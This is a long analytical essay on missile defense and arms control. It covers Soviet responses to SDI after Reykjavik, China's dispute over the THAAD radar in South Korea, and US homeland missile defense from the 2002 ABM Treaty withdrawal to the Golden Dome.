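Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. The Soviet record of their last session, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, begins with an American offer. Under it, neither country would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years. They would halve their strategic offensive weapons in the first five years and eliminate all their offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. Either could then deploy a missile defense. During the session, the two men agreed in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within the ten years.

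Gorbachev also insisted that both countries test missile defenses only in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan said this would destroy his program. Gorbachev offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan accepted. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favor, and they went home without an agreement.

Gorbachev argued that the Soviet Union would be destroying its missiles while the United States tested its shield in space, and that the shield might be ready just as the last missiles disappeared. The same shield is more dangerous to a smaller arsenal, so the danger would grow under the cuts Gorbachev was proposing, which were the deepest possible.

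Reagan replied that a country without missiles would have nothing to threaten the other with, so a shield could do no harm. He compared it to a gas mask, kept in case somebody cheated or a "nuclear maniac" appeared. This is reasonable if both sides really disarm. But if one side hid a few dozen missiles and had the only working shield, it would have an advantage that neither had enjoyed since the 1940s.

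Domestic politics mattered to both men. Reagan said his critics would accuse him of breaking a promise to the American people. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space. Podvig (2013), in a shorter article on the same archive, takes Gorbachev's concern seriously. The defense industry was telling Gorbachev that he could not reduce the Soviet arsenal while SDI continued without limits. By asking Reagan to restrain SDI, he was in effect asking for help in restraining his own weapons builders.

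The restriction might have done little to slow SDI. Yonas believes that the program's scientists had enough basic work to keep them busy for years and that the word "laboratory" could have covered a good deal of it. Reagan, however, described the Soviet package in *National Security Decision Directive 260* as focused on "killing" SDI. According to the American notes of the meeting, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev had denied that the Soviets were trying to bury the program.

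The summit also changed what Gorbachev could allow at home. The government had ordered the industry to fly a version of the Skif laser satellite before its laser was ready. The resulting 37-meter spacecraft, Skif-DM, was mostly a mock-up, but it carried a radar, a low-power laser and practice targets. Launching it would have been awkward while Gorbachev was asking the Americans to keep their tests on the ground. In February 1987 a state commission canceled the target practice, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, allowed the launch only at the last moment.

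On May 15, 1987, the rocket worked, but an error in its guidance system sent the spacecraft into the Pacific. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a major diplomatic setback. Work on the next version had stopped by September. The ground-based projects in D-20 lost priority that year, when new estimates showed they would protect much less than their designers had hoped.

### Cheaper ways through the shield

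On October 14, 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defense. The ministries presented two programs to the leadership in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye, which means "counteraction", would help Soviet missiles get through the defense, and Kontseptsiya-R would attack the American satellites. Under this asymmetric response, the Soviet Union would stop trying to copy the American system and find cheaper ways to beat it.

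Most of the ideas in Protivodeystviye concerned the first few minutes of a missile's flight, known as the boost phase, when its engines are burning. The hot exhaust makes the missile easy to see. SDI's designers wanted to attack at this point because the missile still carries all its warheads, so one hit could destroy ten of them along with their decoys.

Soviet engineers planned to shorten the boost phase with new engines. A missile that burns out sooner gives the satellites less time to shoot. It also burns out at a lower altitude, and each type of space weapon had a minimum altitude at which it could destroy a missile.

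Two other measures were meant to counter lasers, which have to heat one spot until the missile's skin fails. Rotating the missile spreads the beam's energy over a strip all the way around it, and a heat-absorbing coating protects the metal for longer.

The engineers also studied a "modular missile" with several second stages on top of one first stage. The largest Soviet missile would have had eight second stages, and a smaller one between five and ten. When the first stage dropped away, the defense would face many rising targets instead of one. The Soviets estimated that the design would not greatly reduce the weight the missile could carry.

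Once the engines stop, warheads coast through space, where a light decoy travels exactly as a heavy warhead does because there is no air to slow it. The program included better decoys and warheads that could maneuver, so a defender could not reliably predict where to intercept them. The most ambitious idea was a warhead that a rocket would launch but that would glide through the atmosphere for most of its flight. There it would be harder to detect and could avoid defenses designed for objects falling from space.

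Kontseptsiya-R exploited the predictable paths of satellites, a weakness of any shield based in orbit. A separate project, Naryad-V, would have put anti-satellite interceptors on ordinary silo-based missiles, and officials at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred.

Soviet engineers estimated that a Naryad-V interceptor would take between 30 minutes and seven hours to reach its target. To retaliate through an American shield, the Soviet Union might therefore have had to start shooting at satellites long before it launched its missiles. That would have given it a reason to act early in a crisis, so the interceptor could have harmed crisis stability even though it was a cheap way to compete in an arms race.

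The Soviets estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about five percent as much as D-20 and less than one percent as much as SK-1000. Podvig puts countermeasures in general at no more than five percent of the cost of the Soviet SDI. Soviet cost figures are unreliable, as he warns elsewhere, and SK-1000 looks especially expensive because it included a space shuttle. The comparison is also with the Soviet copy of SDI, since nobody knew what the American original would cost. But even if the figures were wrong several times over, the countermeasures would still be much cheaper. The attacker therefore had the advantage by Jervis's test, which measures what it costs to offset a dollar of the other side's spending.

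### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union did not put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They were plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty. The missile forces were also halfway through a modernization, and the next generation of missiles, which could have included the new features, was not due until the mid-1990s.

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
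|---|---|---|
| A-135 | New missile defense for Moscow | Interceptors arrived between 1990 and 1992 |
| Skif | Laser satellite for attacking other satellites | The mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work stopped that year |
| Modular missile | Several second stages on one missile | Stayed on paper |
| Extra shelters and closely packed silos | Helping missiles survive a first strike | Stayed on paper |
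| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket for a fighter aircraft | Interceptor never reached flight tests |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors on missiles in silos | One test flight, in November 1990, which did not reach orbit |
| IS-MU | Improved version of an existing anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Albatros | Long-range missile with a gliding warhead | The warhead flew in 1990, but the missile did not survive in its original form |

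Albatros lasted longest, though it began only partly as an answer to SDI. In early 1987 its design bureau was the only Soviet missile bureau with no long-range missile in development, and Podvig describes Albatros as the bureau's way of getting one. The government canceled the missile in September 1989 but let the bureau keep working on the gliding warhead. Russia tested the warhead again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its response to the missile defenses the United States was then deploying.

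The missile half of the program also continued. In 1989 two other design bureaus began work on a simpler, single-warhead missile that became the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and added a truck-mounted version in 2006. By 1997 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had not built the shield Reagan had asked for. The American multiple-warhead missiles of the 1970s had a similar history.

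Podvig found that the Soviets started several projects to make their missiles better at getting through defenses. This counts against one argument made by SDI's supporters, that a shield of uncertain quality would persuade the Soviets to stop investing in large missiles.

### Why Moscow stopped insisting on limits

At Reykjavik the Soviets had treated SDI, long-range weapons and the intermediate-range missiles in Europe as a single package. On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate separately about the missiles in Europe. In December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846.

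A popular explanation credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, who had just returned from internal exile. At a forum in Moscow that February, with Gorbachev in the audience, Sakharov criticized both SDI and the Soviet habit of making everything else depend on it. Westwick considers this a myth, and the internal documents support him. Gorbachev had already told his advisers in March 1986 that they should overcome their obsession with SDI.

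Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev finally persuaded him with a memorandum that hardly dealt with Soviet security. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal, that right-wing Republicans were strong, and that only a bold offer could produce an agreement before Reagan left office.

Savranskaya and Blanton add that Soviet fear of SDI had faded by then. Velikhov and other scientists had told Gorbachev that it would not work, and two summits had made him less afraid of the United States. Podvig gives much of the credit to the countermeasures, which he says let Soviet leaders reduce their arsenal without worrying about a missile shield. The countermeasures may well have had that effect later, but the leadership did not see the finished plans until July, five months after it had separated the issues. Some of the projects had been running since 1984, so Gorbachev could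 have known in general terms that there was a cheap way to counter SDI.

Although Gorbachev had failed to limit the American defense, the treaty also made it less frightening by eliminating the Pershing IIs, some of the offensive missiles that had made it look like part of a first strike.

At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev told Reagan to go ahead and deploy SDI if he wished, adding, "I think you're wasting money." But the Soviets kept demanding limits on SDI in the talks on long-range weapons until 1989, as Westwick shows. By then Congress was less willing to fund SDI, and the program had moved from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets, which could not attack targets on the ground.

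### Whether SDI helped end the Cold War

Lazzari's *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (2008) divides historians into three schools. One credits SDI with forcing Soviet concessions, another holds that it prolonged the Cold War by obstructing negotiations, and a third regards it as a helpful but secondary influence.

Some evidence for the first school comes from Gorbachev himself. Before Reykjavik, he warned that the Soviet Union might be drawn into an arms race that was "beyond our strength" and that it would lose. His military advisers were giving him frightening reports, including one that the Soviets were four or five years behind in research on space-based defenses. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI may have pushed the Soviets "over the edge".

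But the timing of the concessions doesn't fit this theory. When the Soviets returned to arms talks after walking out in 1983, their positions on offensive weapons had not changed significantly. In 1985 and 1986, when they feared SDI most, they refused to make any reductions unless Reagan limited it. They gave way in 1987, when they were less afraid. The economic version of the theory is weaker still. Most of the Soviet projects were older than SDI, and few of the new ones got past plans on paper. Podvig found that the cost of military programs was not prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions. Gorbachev's remark shows that he had thought about the expense earlier, but he was talking about a future arms race, which the cheap countermeasures gave him a way to avoid.

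Podvig belongs to the second school, and Reykjavik is his best evidence. It is easy to exaggerate what the world lost there. A group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, told Soviet officials in February 1987 that Congress would never have ratified an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. Halving the long-range arsenals was more realistic, and Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty to do so in 1988. In October 1987, the last obstacle to agreeing on its main terms was a dispute about SDI, over how long both countries would promise to stay in the 1972 treaty. The two governments did not sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until 1991.

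Lazzari prefers the third school. He argues that Gorbachev would probably have tried to end the Cold War even without SDI, because of the economy and Soviet politics, and that SDI gave him one more reason. The first claim is convincing, but the second depends partly on Lazzari treating the INF Treaty as the end of the Cold War, since the Soviets agreed to negotiate that treaty only after they had stopped making limits on SDI a condition.

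The evidence fits the second school best, at least for arms control. The Soviets signed the INF Treaty less than a year after they separated it from SDI. They kept START linked to SDI until 1989, and those negotiations took four years longer. SDI did not cause all of the delay, because the two sides also disagreed about limits on particular types of weapon, and Reagan's officials were fighting among themselves.

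## China's objection to the THAAD missile defense battery in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that an American battery of the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system would go to South Korea. The Chinese foreign ministry condemned the decision within half an hour. The Soviet Union had objected to American defenses designed to stop Soviet missiles, but this battery was meant to stop North Korean ones. In a statement published by U.S. Forces Korea, the American command there, the two allies promised that it would be "focused solely on North Korean nuclear and missile threats".

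### A defense against North Korea

China's president, Xi Jinping, asked South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, to refuse THAAD as early as July 2014. Park's government avoided the question for more than a year by insisting there had been no request, no consultation and no decision. North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016 and satellite launch in February ended this evasion.

North Korea then had perhaps 1,000 ballistic missiles, according to an American estimate cited in *Missile defense and strategic stability* (Sankaran and Fearey, 2017). In March 2014 it had fired two of its medium-range Nodong missiles on an unusually steep path, so they traveled only about half their normal distance. A missile launched this way climbs higher and comes down faster, probably too fast for the Patriot interceptors already in South Korea. THAAD's interceptors fly more than twice as fast as Patriot's and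 can reach targets about 200 kilometers away. *Rockets' Red Glare* (Watts, 2018) points out that they could help protect places such as the port of Pusan, which North Korea might attack early in a war.

The battery has a radar, a control station and six truck-mounted launchers with eight interceptors each, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). Its 48 interceptors could not stop a salvo of hundreds of missiles. They could also do little for Seoul, because the rockets and artillery that threaten it from just across the border fly too low. Chinese commentators stressed these limits and reasoned that if THAAD was no use against North Korea, it must be there for another purpose. Some of them also warned that it would start an arms race on the Korean peninsula, though Watts notes that a useless weapon would be unlikely to start one.

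China's technical argument was about THAAD's radar. The interceptors posed no threat to China's ability to retaliate against the United States, because THAAD destroys missiles as they come down near the battery, at altitudes of up to about 150 kilometers. A Chinese missile bound for America would be out of reach, still climbing over China or coasting through space. Gomez (2017), in *THAAD and the Future of Strategic Stability in East Asia*, makes the same point about the interceptors but adds that THAAD could help other American defenses track such a missile.

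### What the radar might add

The United States defends its own territory with a separate system, which had 44 interceptors when Watts was writing. An interceptor has to distinguish a warhead from its decoys in space and hit it. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in *South Korea's THAAD* (2016), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, that the radar in South Korea would make this easier.

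Published estimates of the range at which the THAAD radar can detect a warhead run from 870 to 1,500 kilometers, and Wu uses the higher figure as China's worst case. The radar might detect the rocket's upper stage, a much bigger target, at 3,000 kilometers. Turning the radar toward North Korea would barely help China, because many Chinese missiles would still cross its field of view, only a little later. Wu estimates that the radar could track most Chinese missiles aimed at the continental United States and the upper stages of all of them.

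This information could help the American interceptors. With earlier warning, the defense could fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire again only if it missed, which saves interceptors. The spent upper stage flies near the warhead, so even a rough track of it would show the defense where to look. In some cases the radar might also track the missile as it releases its warhead and decoys, which would let the defense tell them apart.

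Li explains that South Korea would be a good place to observe Chinese warheads because a radar there would see them from behind as they flew away over northeastern China. A warhead is a cone whose smooth nose and sides reflect very little of a radar's beam back to it. The back is less smooth and reflects much more, so the radar could detect the warhead at a greater distance. Most radars that guard the United States would face the front of an approaching warhead, and designers make decoys that look the same from the front. From behind, the warhead might differ from its decoys in some consistent way, and the radar could study any such differences in peacetime by watching Chinese test flights.

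Sorting warheads from decoys matters far more against a small retaliatory force than against a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten Chinese missiles survive an American first strike and that each releases one warhead and nine identical decoys. The 44 American interceptors then face 100 objects. If each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target, about eight of the ten warheads get through. If the defense can identify the warheads, it can fire four interceptors at each, and on average fewer than one gets through. Against 300 surviving warheads, identifying them would make little difference.

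According to Watts, China had only 75 to 100 intercontinental missiles at the time, and Wu adds that it was generally believed to store its warheads separately. Very few missiles might therefore be ready to fire after a surprise attack. Even so, Wu concludes that the radar would leave China's deterrent "undermined, not neutralised". He does not claim that it would allow the perfect sorting assumed in this example.

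Wu and Li both proposed guiding the THAAD interceptors with one of the Israeli-made Green Pine radars that South Korea already owned, which had a range of about 500 kilometers. Li thought South Korea would lose no protection, because North Korea is small enough for that range to suffice. Neither shows that an Israeli radar would work with American interceptors, and the allies kept the American radar. The proposal was still a useful test of China's complaint, because it would have left the interceptors in place and removed only the radar that could see deep into China. But it came from two scholars, and it would not have satisfied a government that mainly wanted the Americans to stay out of South Korea's defenses.

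### The case that the radar cannot see enough

Sankaran and Fearey calculated the radar's range and found that it posed no threat to China's deterrent. They assumed that a warhead has a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects a radar beam) of about 0.01 square meters. The radar could then track it at about 800 kilometers under favorable assumptions and about 600 under more realistic ones. They modeled the radar near Seoul and plotted the paths of Chinese missiles from known launch sites. Even with a range of 800 kilometers, the radar could detect only one of the missiles, and China could fire that one on a steeper path to avoid detection. The United States eventually put the radar in Seongju, in the southeast, which strengthens Sankaran and Fearey's case because it is farther from China.

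They did not test Li's main claim, however. The highest cross-section they tried was 0.025 square meters, and Li argues that the back of a warhead reflects much more than the front. How much more would it have to reflect? In the standard radar equation, range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section:

range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

A target must therefore reflect 16 times as strongly to be visible from twice as far. To increase the radar's range from 800 kilometers to the 1,500 that Wu assumes, the back of the warhead would need a radar cross-section of about 0.12 square meters, 12 times the figure that Sankaran and Fearey used. If the range started at 600 kilometers, the cross-section would need to be about 40 times their figure. Distinguishing a warhead from a decoy also takes a stronger signal than detecting it. If it takes the strongest signal that Sankaran and Fearey considered,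 the radar's range shrinks by a third.

Li gives no figure for the back of a Chinese warhead, and China is unlikely to publish one. The calculation therefore shows how much would have to be true for the Chinese argument to work, but not that the argument is false. It also leaves out the spent upper stage, which is far larger than a warhead. Sankaran and Fearey note that American satellites can already track any missile by the heat of its engines. But that heat disappears when the engines stop, and Wu argued that the stage keeps flying beside the warhead afterwards.

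American officials replied more simply that they already had similar radars in the region. Two of the same model were in Japan, without interceptors, and the United States also had satellites, radars on ships, and a very large radar on a floating platform. Watts concludes that one more radar would not add much. Li disagrees because the radar in South Korea would be behind the warheads. China had also complained about the radars in Japan, in much the same language, so it did not invent the objection to put pressure on Seoul. In a 2013 article, three years before the decision, Wu had already written that China's "red line" was for such a radar to watch Chinese missiles release their decoys.

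The allies could also promise not to use the radar in the way China feared. It has a shorter-range mode for guiding THAAD's own interceptors and a longer-range mode for sending early warning to other defenses. According to the Chinese press, Park assured Xi that the radar would stay in the shorter-range mode. A Chinese scholar dismissed the promise as "hogwash" because the Americans could easily upgrade the radar. The two modes reportedly use the same equipment with different software, and switching between them may take no more than eight hours. Chance reports in *THAAD Deployment in South Korea* that the physicist Theodore Postol doubted the radar had separate modes at all. In either case, China had no way to check from outside which software was running.

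In early 2016 the United States offered to brief Chinese officials on what the radar could do. China turned the offer down, and its foreign ministry said that it did not regard the matter "as simply a technical one". Watts observes that a convincing briefing would have had to reveal weaknesses that China could exploit with its conventional missiles. A briefing also would not have settled concerns about future defenses. Wu wrote that China was worried about how far American missile defenses would grow, not about the existing ones, and he took the decision on THAAD as a sign that the United States would ignore Chinese concerns when it built the next ones.

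### The worry about alliances

Many American analysts think China cared more about South Korea's alliance with the United States than about the radar. Glaser, who distinguished insecure states from greedy ones, is one of them, and Watts reaches the same conclusion.

Missile defense requires allies' armed forces to work together unusually closely. Interceptors may have only a short time to reach an incoming missile, so the allies have to share radar data instantly and agree beforehand on who may fire. Japan had changed its laws to let its prime minister delegate that authority in advance, and it had moved its air defense headquarters onto an American base. Chinese planners could reasonably expect something similar in South Korea. They were also watching relations between South Korea and Japan, which have a bitter history and no alliance. In November 2016 the two countries signed an agreement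 to share military intelligence, four years after South Korean public opposition had stopped an earlier version.

There is reason for caution about this explanation, because American analysts would be expected to reach it whether or not it was true. Chance notes that each side reasoned the same way about the other. Chinese analysts could not see how THAAD would help against North Korea, so they concluded that its real target was China. Americans who could not see how it would harm China concluded that China's real complaint was about the alliance.

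This kind of suspicion is hard to remove when the defense is aimed at a third country. North Korea lies between South Korea and northeastern China, so a powerful radar pointed at North Korea also covers part of China. China can't tell from the equipment whether the North Korean threat is the reason for the radar or an excuse for it. Reducing the radar's power might reassure China, but the United States and South Korea would worry about weakening their defense against North Korea, whose missiles were improving every year. Only North Korea could have made the battery unnecessary by changing its behavior, and it had no part in the argument between the other three countries.

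The dispute also made it harder to deal with North Korea. The UN Security Council met in August 2016 to discuss a North Korean missile test. According to Arms Control Today, a journal on weapons policy, China wanted the Council's statement to say that deploying missile defenses against North Korea would "escalate tensions". The United States and others refused, and the Council issued no statement.

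### How China punished South Korea

China put most of its pressure on South Korea, which was providing the land, and little on the United States, which owned the battery. It never admitted to imposing sanctions. Officials gave instructions orally or enforced ordinary regulations unusually strictly, and the government attributed the rest to public anger. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* describes what happened to each industry.

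| South Korean business | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lotte, the conglomerate that gave up a golf course for the site | By August 2017 officials had shut 74 of its 112 supermarkets in China, mostly over fire safety, and Lotte had closed 13 more; it lost an estimated $1.78 billion that year |
| Tourism | Officials told travel agents to cancel group tours from mid-March 2017; Chinese arrivals fell by 48.3 percent that year |
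| Entertainment | Chinese organizers canceled concerts, and regulators stopped approving South Korean shows, films and video games |
| Cars | Consumers boycotted Hyundai and Kia, whose sales in China fell by more than 30 percent in 2017 |
| Semiconductors | Exports to China more than doubled |

Estimates of the total damage vary with what they include. South Korea's parliamentary budget office estimated that the tourism industry lost 7.5 trillion won ($6.8 billion) in the first nine months of 2017, according to The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours estimated at 7.5 tln won* (2020). In *South Korean Losses from China's THAAD Retaliation Continue to Grow*, Stangarone estimated losses of more than $10 billion across tourism, Lotte, confectionery and Chinese investment. Yet South Korea's total exports to China rose by almost 15 percent in 2017. China spared the chips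 and components that its own factories needed and targeted industries whose products Chinese customers could easily replace or do without.

The sanctions show that China wanted to influence South Korea's choices, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the radar was, because they cost China little. McNamara's expensive extra warheads were better evidence of fear, and the equivalent for China would be a change in its nuclear forces. Wu predicted that China would build more nuclear weapons, and Gomez thought it might also put more warheads on each missile and keep its forces on higher alert, which would harm crisis stability. China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then, but China also had larger American defenses than THAAD to worry about, and other reasons to build.

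### The 2017 understanding and the battery today

The radar and the first two launchers were working by early May 2017, just before South Koreans elected a new president, Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against the deployment. In June he delayed the other four launchers for an environmental review, but within weeks his government was discussing their installation with the Americans. China's foreign minister complained in August that this had spoiled the improvement in relations with South Korea, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2017).

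China and South Korea settled the dispute that autumn, after the battery was complete. On October 30 the South Korean foreign minister told parliament that Seoul was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American regional missile defense network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day Beijing and Seoul announced that they would restore normal relations. China repeated that it opposed THAAD, and they agreed to discuss it through military channels. Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?* calls the settlement a partial success for Xi and points out that the foreign minister's three statements, known as the "three noes", mostly restated Seoul's existing views.

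The terms China accepted are the best evidence that it cared about the alliance. China began to relax the sanctions even though the radar stayed where it was, with no known restriction on its power or software. Two of the three assurances concerned South Korea's ties with the United States and Japan. South Korea's promise to stay out of an American network did not protect China against the radar, because the radar belongs to the US Army, which can send its data wherever it likes. However, China may have taken the most it could get, since another year of sanctions was unlikely to remove a finished battery. Chinese specialists seem to have had a real technical fear of the radar, but that fear does not seem to have determined what their government would accept.

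The two governments later argued about what Seoul had promised in this settlement, and Daum's *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three Nos* found no official document from either setting out the terms. China also eased its sanctions slowly. At first it allowed group tours only from Beijing and Shandong province, and the tourists could not visit Lotte's duty-free shops.

The battery is still in Seongju, though its launchers moved to Osan Air Base in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Washington Post reported that month that parts of the system were on their way to the Middle East. President Lee Jae Myung said that Seoul objected but could not stop the Americans from moving their own weapons, according to Military Times' *Iran war may force US to shift missile defenses from South Korea* (2026). General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in South Korea,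 told the Senate in April that THAAD had stayed in the country, though he was sending munitions elsewhere. All six launchers were back by June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026). As Lee's remark shows, South Korea does not control the radar, so its assurances about it could never have reassured China much.

In December 2026 Brunson told reporters that the two allies had set up a joint planning cell to work out how to keep other countries, "namely China and Russia", out of a war in Korea. He said they had not been doing this two years earlier (Hwang, 2026, *USFK chief names China, Russia in defense planning*). The allies may have been sincere in 2016 when they said the battery was only for North Korea, but they were describing its purpose at the time. Their alliance, which operates the battery, now plans for China as well.

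## American homeland missile defense from 2002 to the Golden Dome

China thought the radar in Seongju would help the American interceptors in Alaska and California. Those interceptors give some protection to the whole country, which the 1972 treaty prohibited, so the United States had to leave the treaty before it could build them. For more than twenty years American governments said the system was meant to defend against small arsenals such as North Korea's. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense against Russia and China as well.

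### Leaving the treaty

On December 13, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the diplomatic note. Bush said the greatest dangers now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty kept the United States from developing defenses against their missiles. He also said Russia was becoming a partner, and called the old idea of peace through mutual retaliation a "grim theory".

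Vladimir Putin answered the same day. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said with "full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia. The White House welcomed his statement and agreed that the decision was not a threat to Russia in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

Putin explained that Russia and the United States, unlike other nuclear powers, had long been able to get their missiles through a defense, so he was not relying on Bush's good intentions. China, one of those other powers, then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States.

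The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on June 13, 2002, according to Boese's *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. That December, Bush signed an unpublished directive on missile defense. The directive named North Korea as a key threat and described a defense as a hedge against military surprises and intelligence failures, according to the Washington Times (2003). Bush announced the first deployment a day after signing it, calling the deployment "modest" but also a "starting point for improved and expanded capabilities later", as Arms Control Today reported. The system had failed a test less than a week before the announcement.

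### Forty-four interceptors

Ground-based Midcourse Defense uses a large rocket to carry a small vehicle into space, where the vehicle tries to collide with a warhead coasting toward the United States. The vehicle carries no explosive, so it must hit the warhead directly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* counts eight interceptors in Alaska and California at the end of 2004. By the end of 2017 there were 44, including 40 in Alaska. In tests from 1999 through 2023, interceptors hit their targets in about a dozen of some twenty attempts.

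The defense can help make up for those poor results by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four of them will all miss only about 4 percent of the time. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can deal with 11 warheads. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three. The physicists Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubt that the tests show much about a real war. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), they write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defenses over about seventy years without ever demonstrating that any of them could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

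Even so-called limited attacks may now be too large for the system to stop. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each, or 60 warheads if each missile carries three. A small Russian or Chinese strike, meant to frighten the United States into backing down, might also involve about 60 warheads, on a dozen missiles. The Pentagon plans to buy 20 newer interceptors, but Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, expects that even these will not keep pace with North Korea. Ellis wants much larger defenses, while Lamb and Grego oppose them, so their agreement that the present system is weak carries some weight.

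### Russia's new weapons

On March 1, 2018, Putin devoted much of his annual address to new nuclear weapons, which he presented as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Four of the weapons could reach the United States from Russia.

| Weapon | How it would avoid American defenses | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a very large intercontinental missile | It could approach over the South Pole, while most American radars face north | It flew successfully in April 2022, but a failed test in September 2024 destroyed the silo |
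| Avangard, a gliding warhead | It maneuvers inside the atmosphere, below the height at which the interceptors in Alaska work | Russia put it into service in December 2019 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | It flies low and has enough range to take a roundabout route | Russia announced a flight of 14,000 kilometers in October 2025 |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | It travels by sea, where no missile defense can reach it | Russia announced a test the same month |

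In *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) treat the two demonstrations of October 2025 as a sign that rivals would respond to a more ambitious missile defense with weapons that no defense can stop.

The American system did not threaten Russia in 2001, and the interceptors that existed by 2018 do not explain how it could have made these weapons necessary. New START, the last arms control treaty between the two countries, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. If an American first strike destroyed all but 12 percent of the Russian ones, 186 would remain. Even if each of the 44 interceptors then destroyed one warhead, which is far better than anyone expects, about 140 would still arrive.

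Some of the new weapons also had other causes. Avangard descends from a gliding warhead that Soviet designers began developing in the 1980s, and Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. Putin was also two weeks from an election. Burevestnik and Poseidon are harder to explain without missile defense. Ordinary missiles can already destroy any American city more quickly, so a country that expected them to get through would have little military reason to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile or drone. Prestige may explain part of the expense. The rest looks like insurance against a far larger American defense in the future, much as McNamara's extra warheads were insurance against a larger Soviet one.

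### China's larger arsenal

American missile defense could plausibly threaten China's retaliatory force, because China kept that force small. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads. In a December 2025 report, it put the number in the low 600s for 2024 and expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also dug more than 300 new missile silos.

Ellis argues that this growth is out of proportion to the modest American system and that China must therefore have other motives. The proportion is less obvious than it looks. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a leaky shield, that 12 percent of China's warheads survive a first strike and that every American interceptor destroys one. China then needs about 370 more warheads to offset 44 interceptors:

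44 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 367

That is close to the number China added between the two Pentagon estimates, but the calculation is very pessimistic. If the Americans fire four interceptors at each warhead, they stop only 11, and China needs about 90 more warheads. Even on the pessimistic assumptions, an increase of 800 by 2030 would be more than twice what China needs to offset the existing interceptors. China could also have offset them without any new warheads, by protecting about a third of its original 200 or so from a first strike instead of an eighth.

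The timing leaves it unclear whether American missile defense drove China's nuclear buildup. China's arsenal grew slowly for well over a decade after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which counts against the withdrawal as the main cause. The rapid growth came after the number of interceptors had reached 44 and Congress had widened the system's purpose in 2016. By then, relations had also worsened over Taiwan and trade, and American submarine-launched missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos.

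Ellis thinks China wants weapons with which to coerce its neighbors and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. A government that means to threaten American cities during such a war has to worry that American interceptors will stop its missiles, just as a government that only wants to deter a first strike does. China's concern about missile defense is therefore compatible with either a defensive or an aggressive purpose, and a state that is both insecure and greedy in Glaser's sense would behave in much the same way.

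In November 2026, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 American weapons, as Liang (2026) reports in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*. If Trump described the exchange accurately, the Chinese asked for cuts to American offensive weapons rather than interceptors in return for stopping their buildup. This is only Trump's summary of a bargaining position, but it fits the view that missile defense contributes to China's buildup and is probably not the largest cause.

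### The Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump signed his order on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office. He first called the project the Iron Dome for America, after Israel's defense against short-range rockets, and soon renamed it the Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* (2025) explains that it is supposed to stop "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including nuclear attacks on cities by Russia or China. That would make it an area defense against the two largest rival arsenals.

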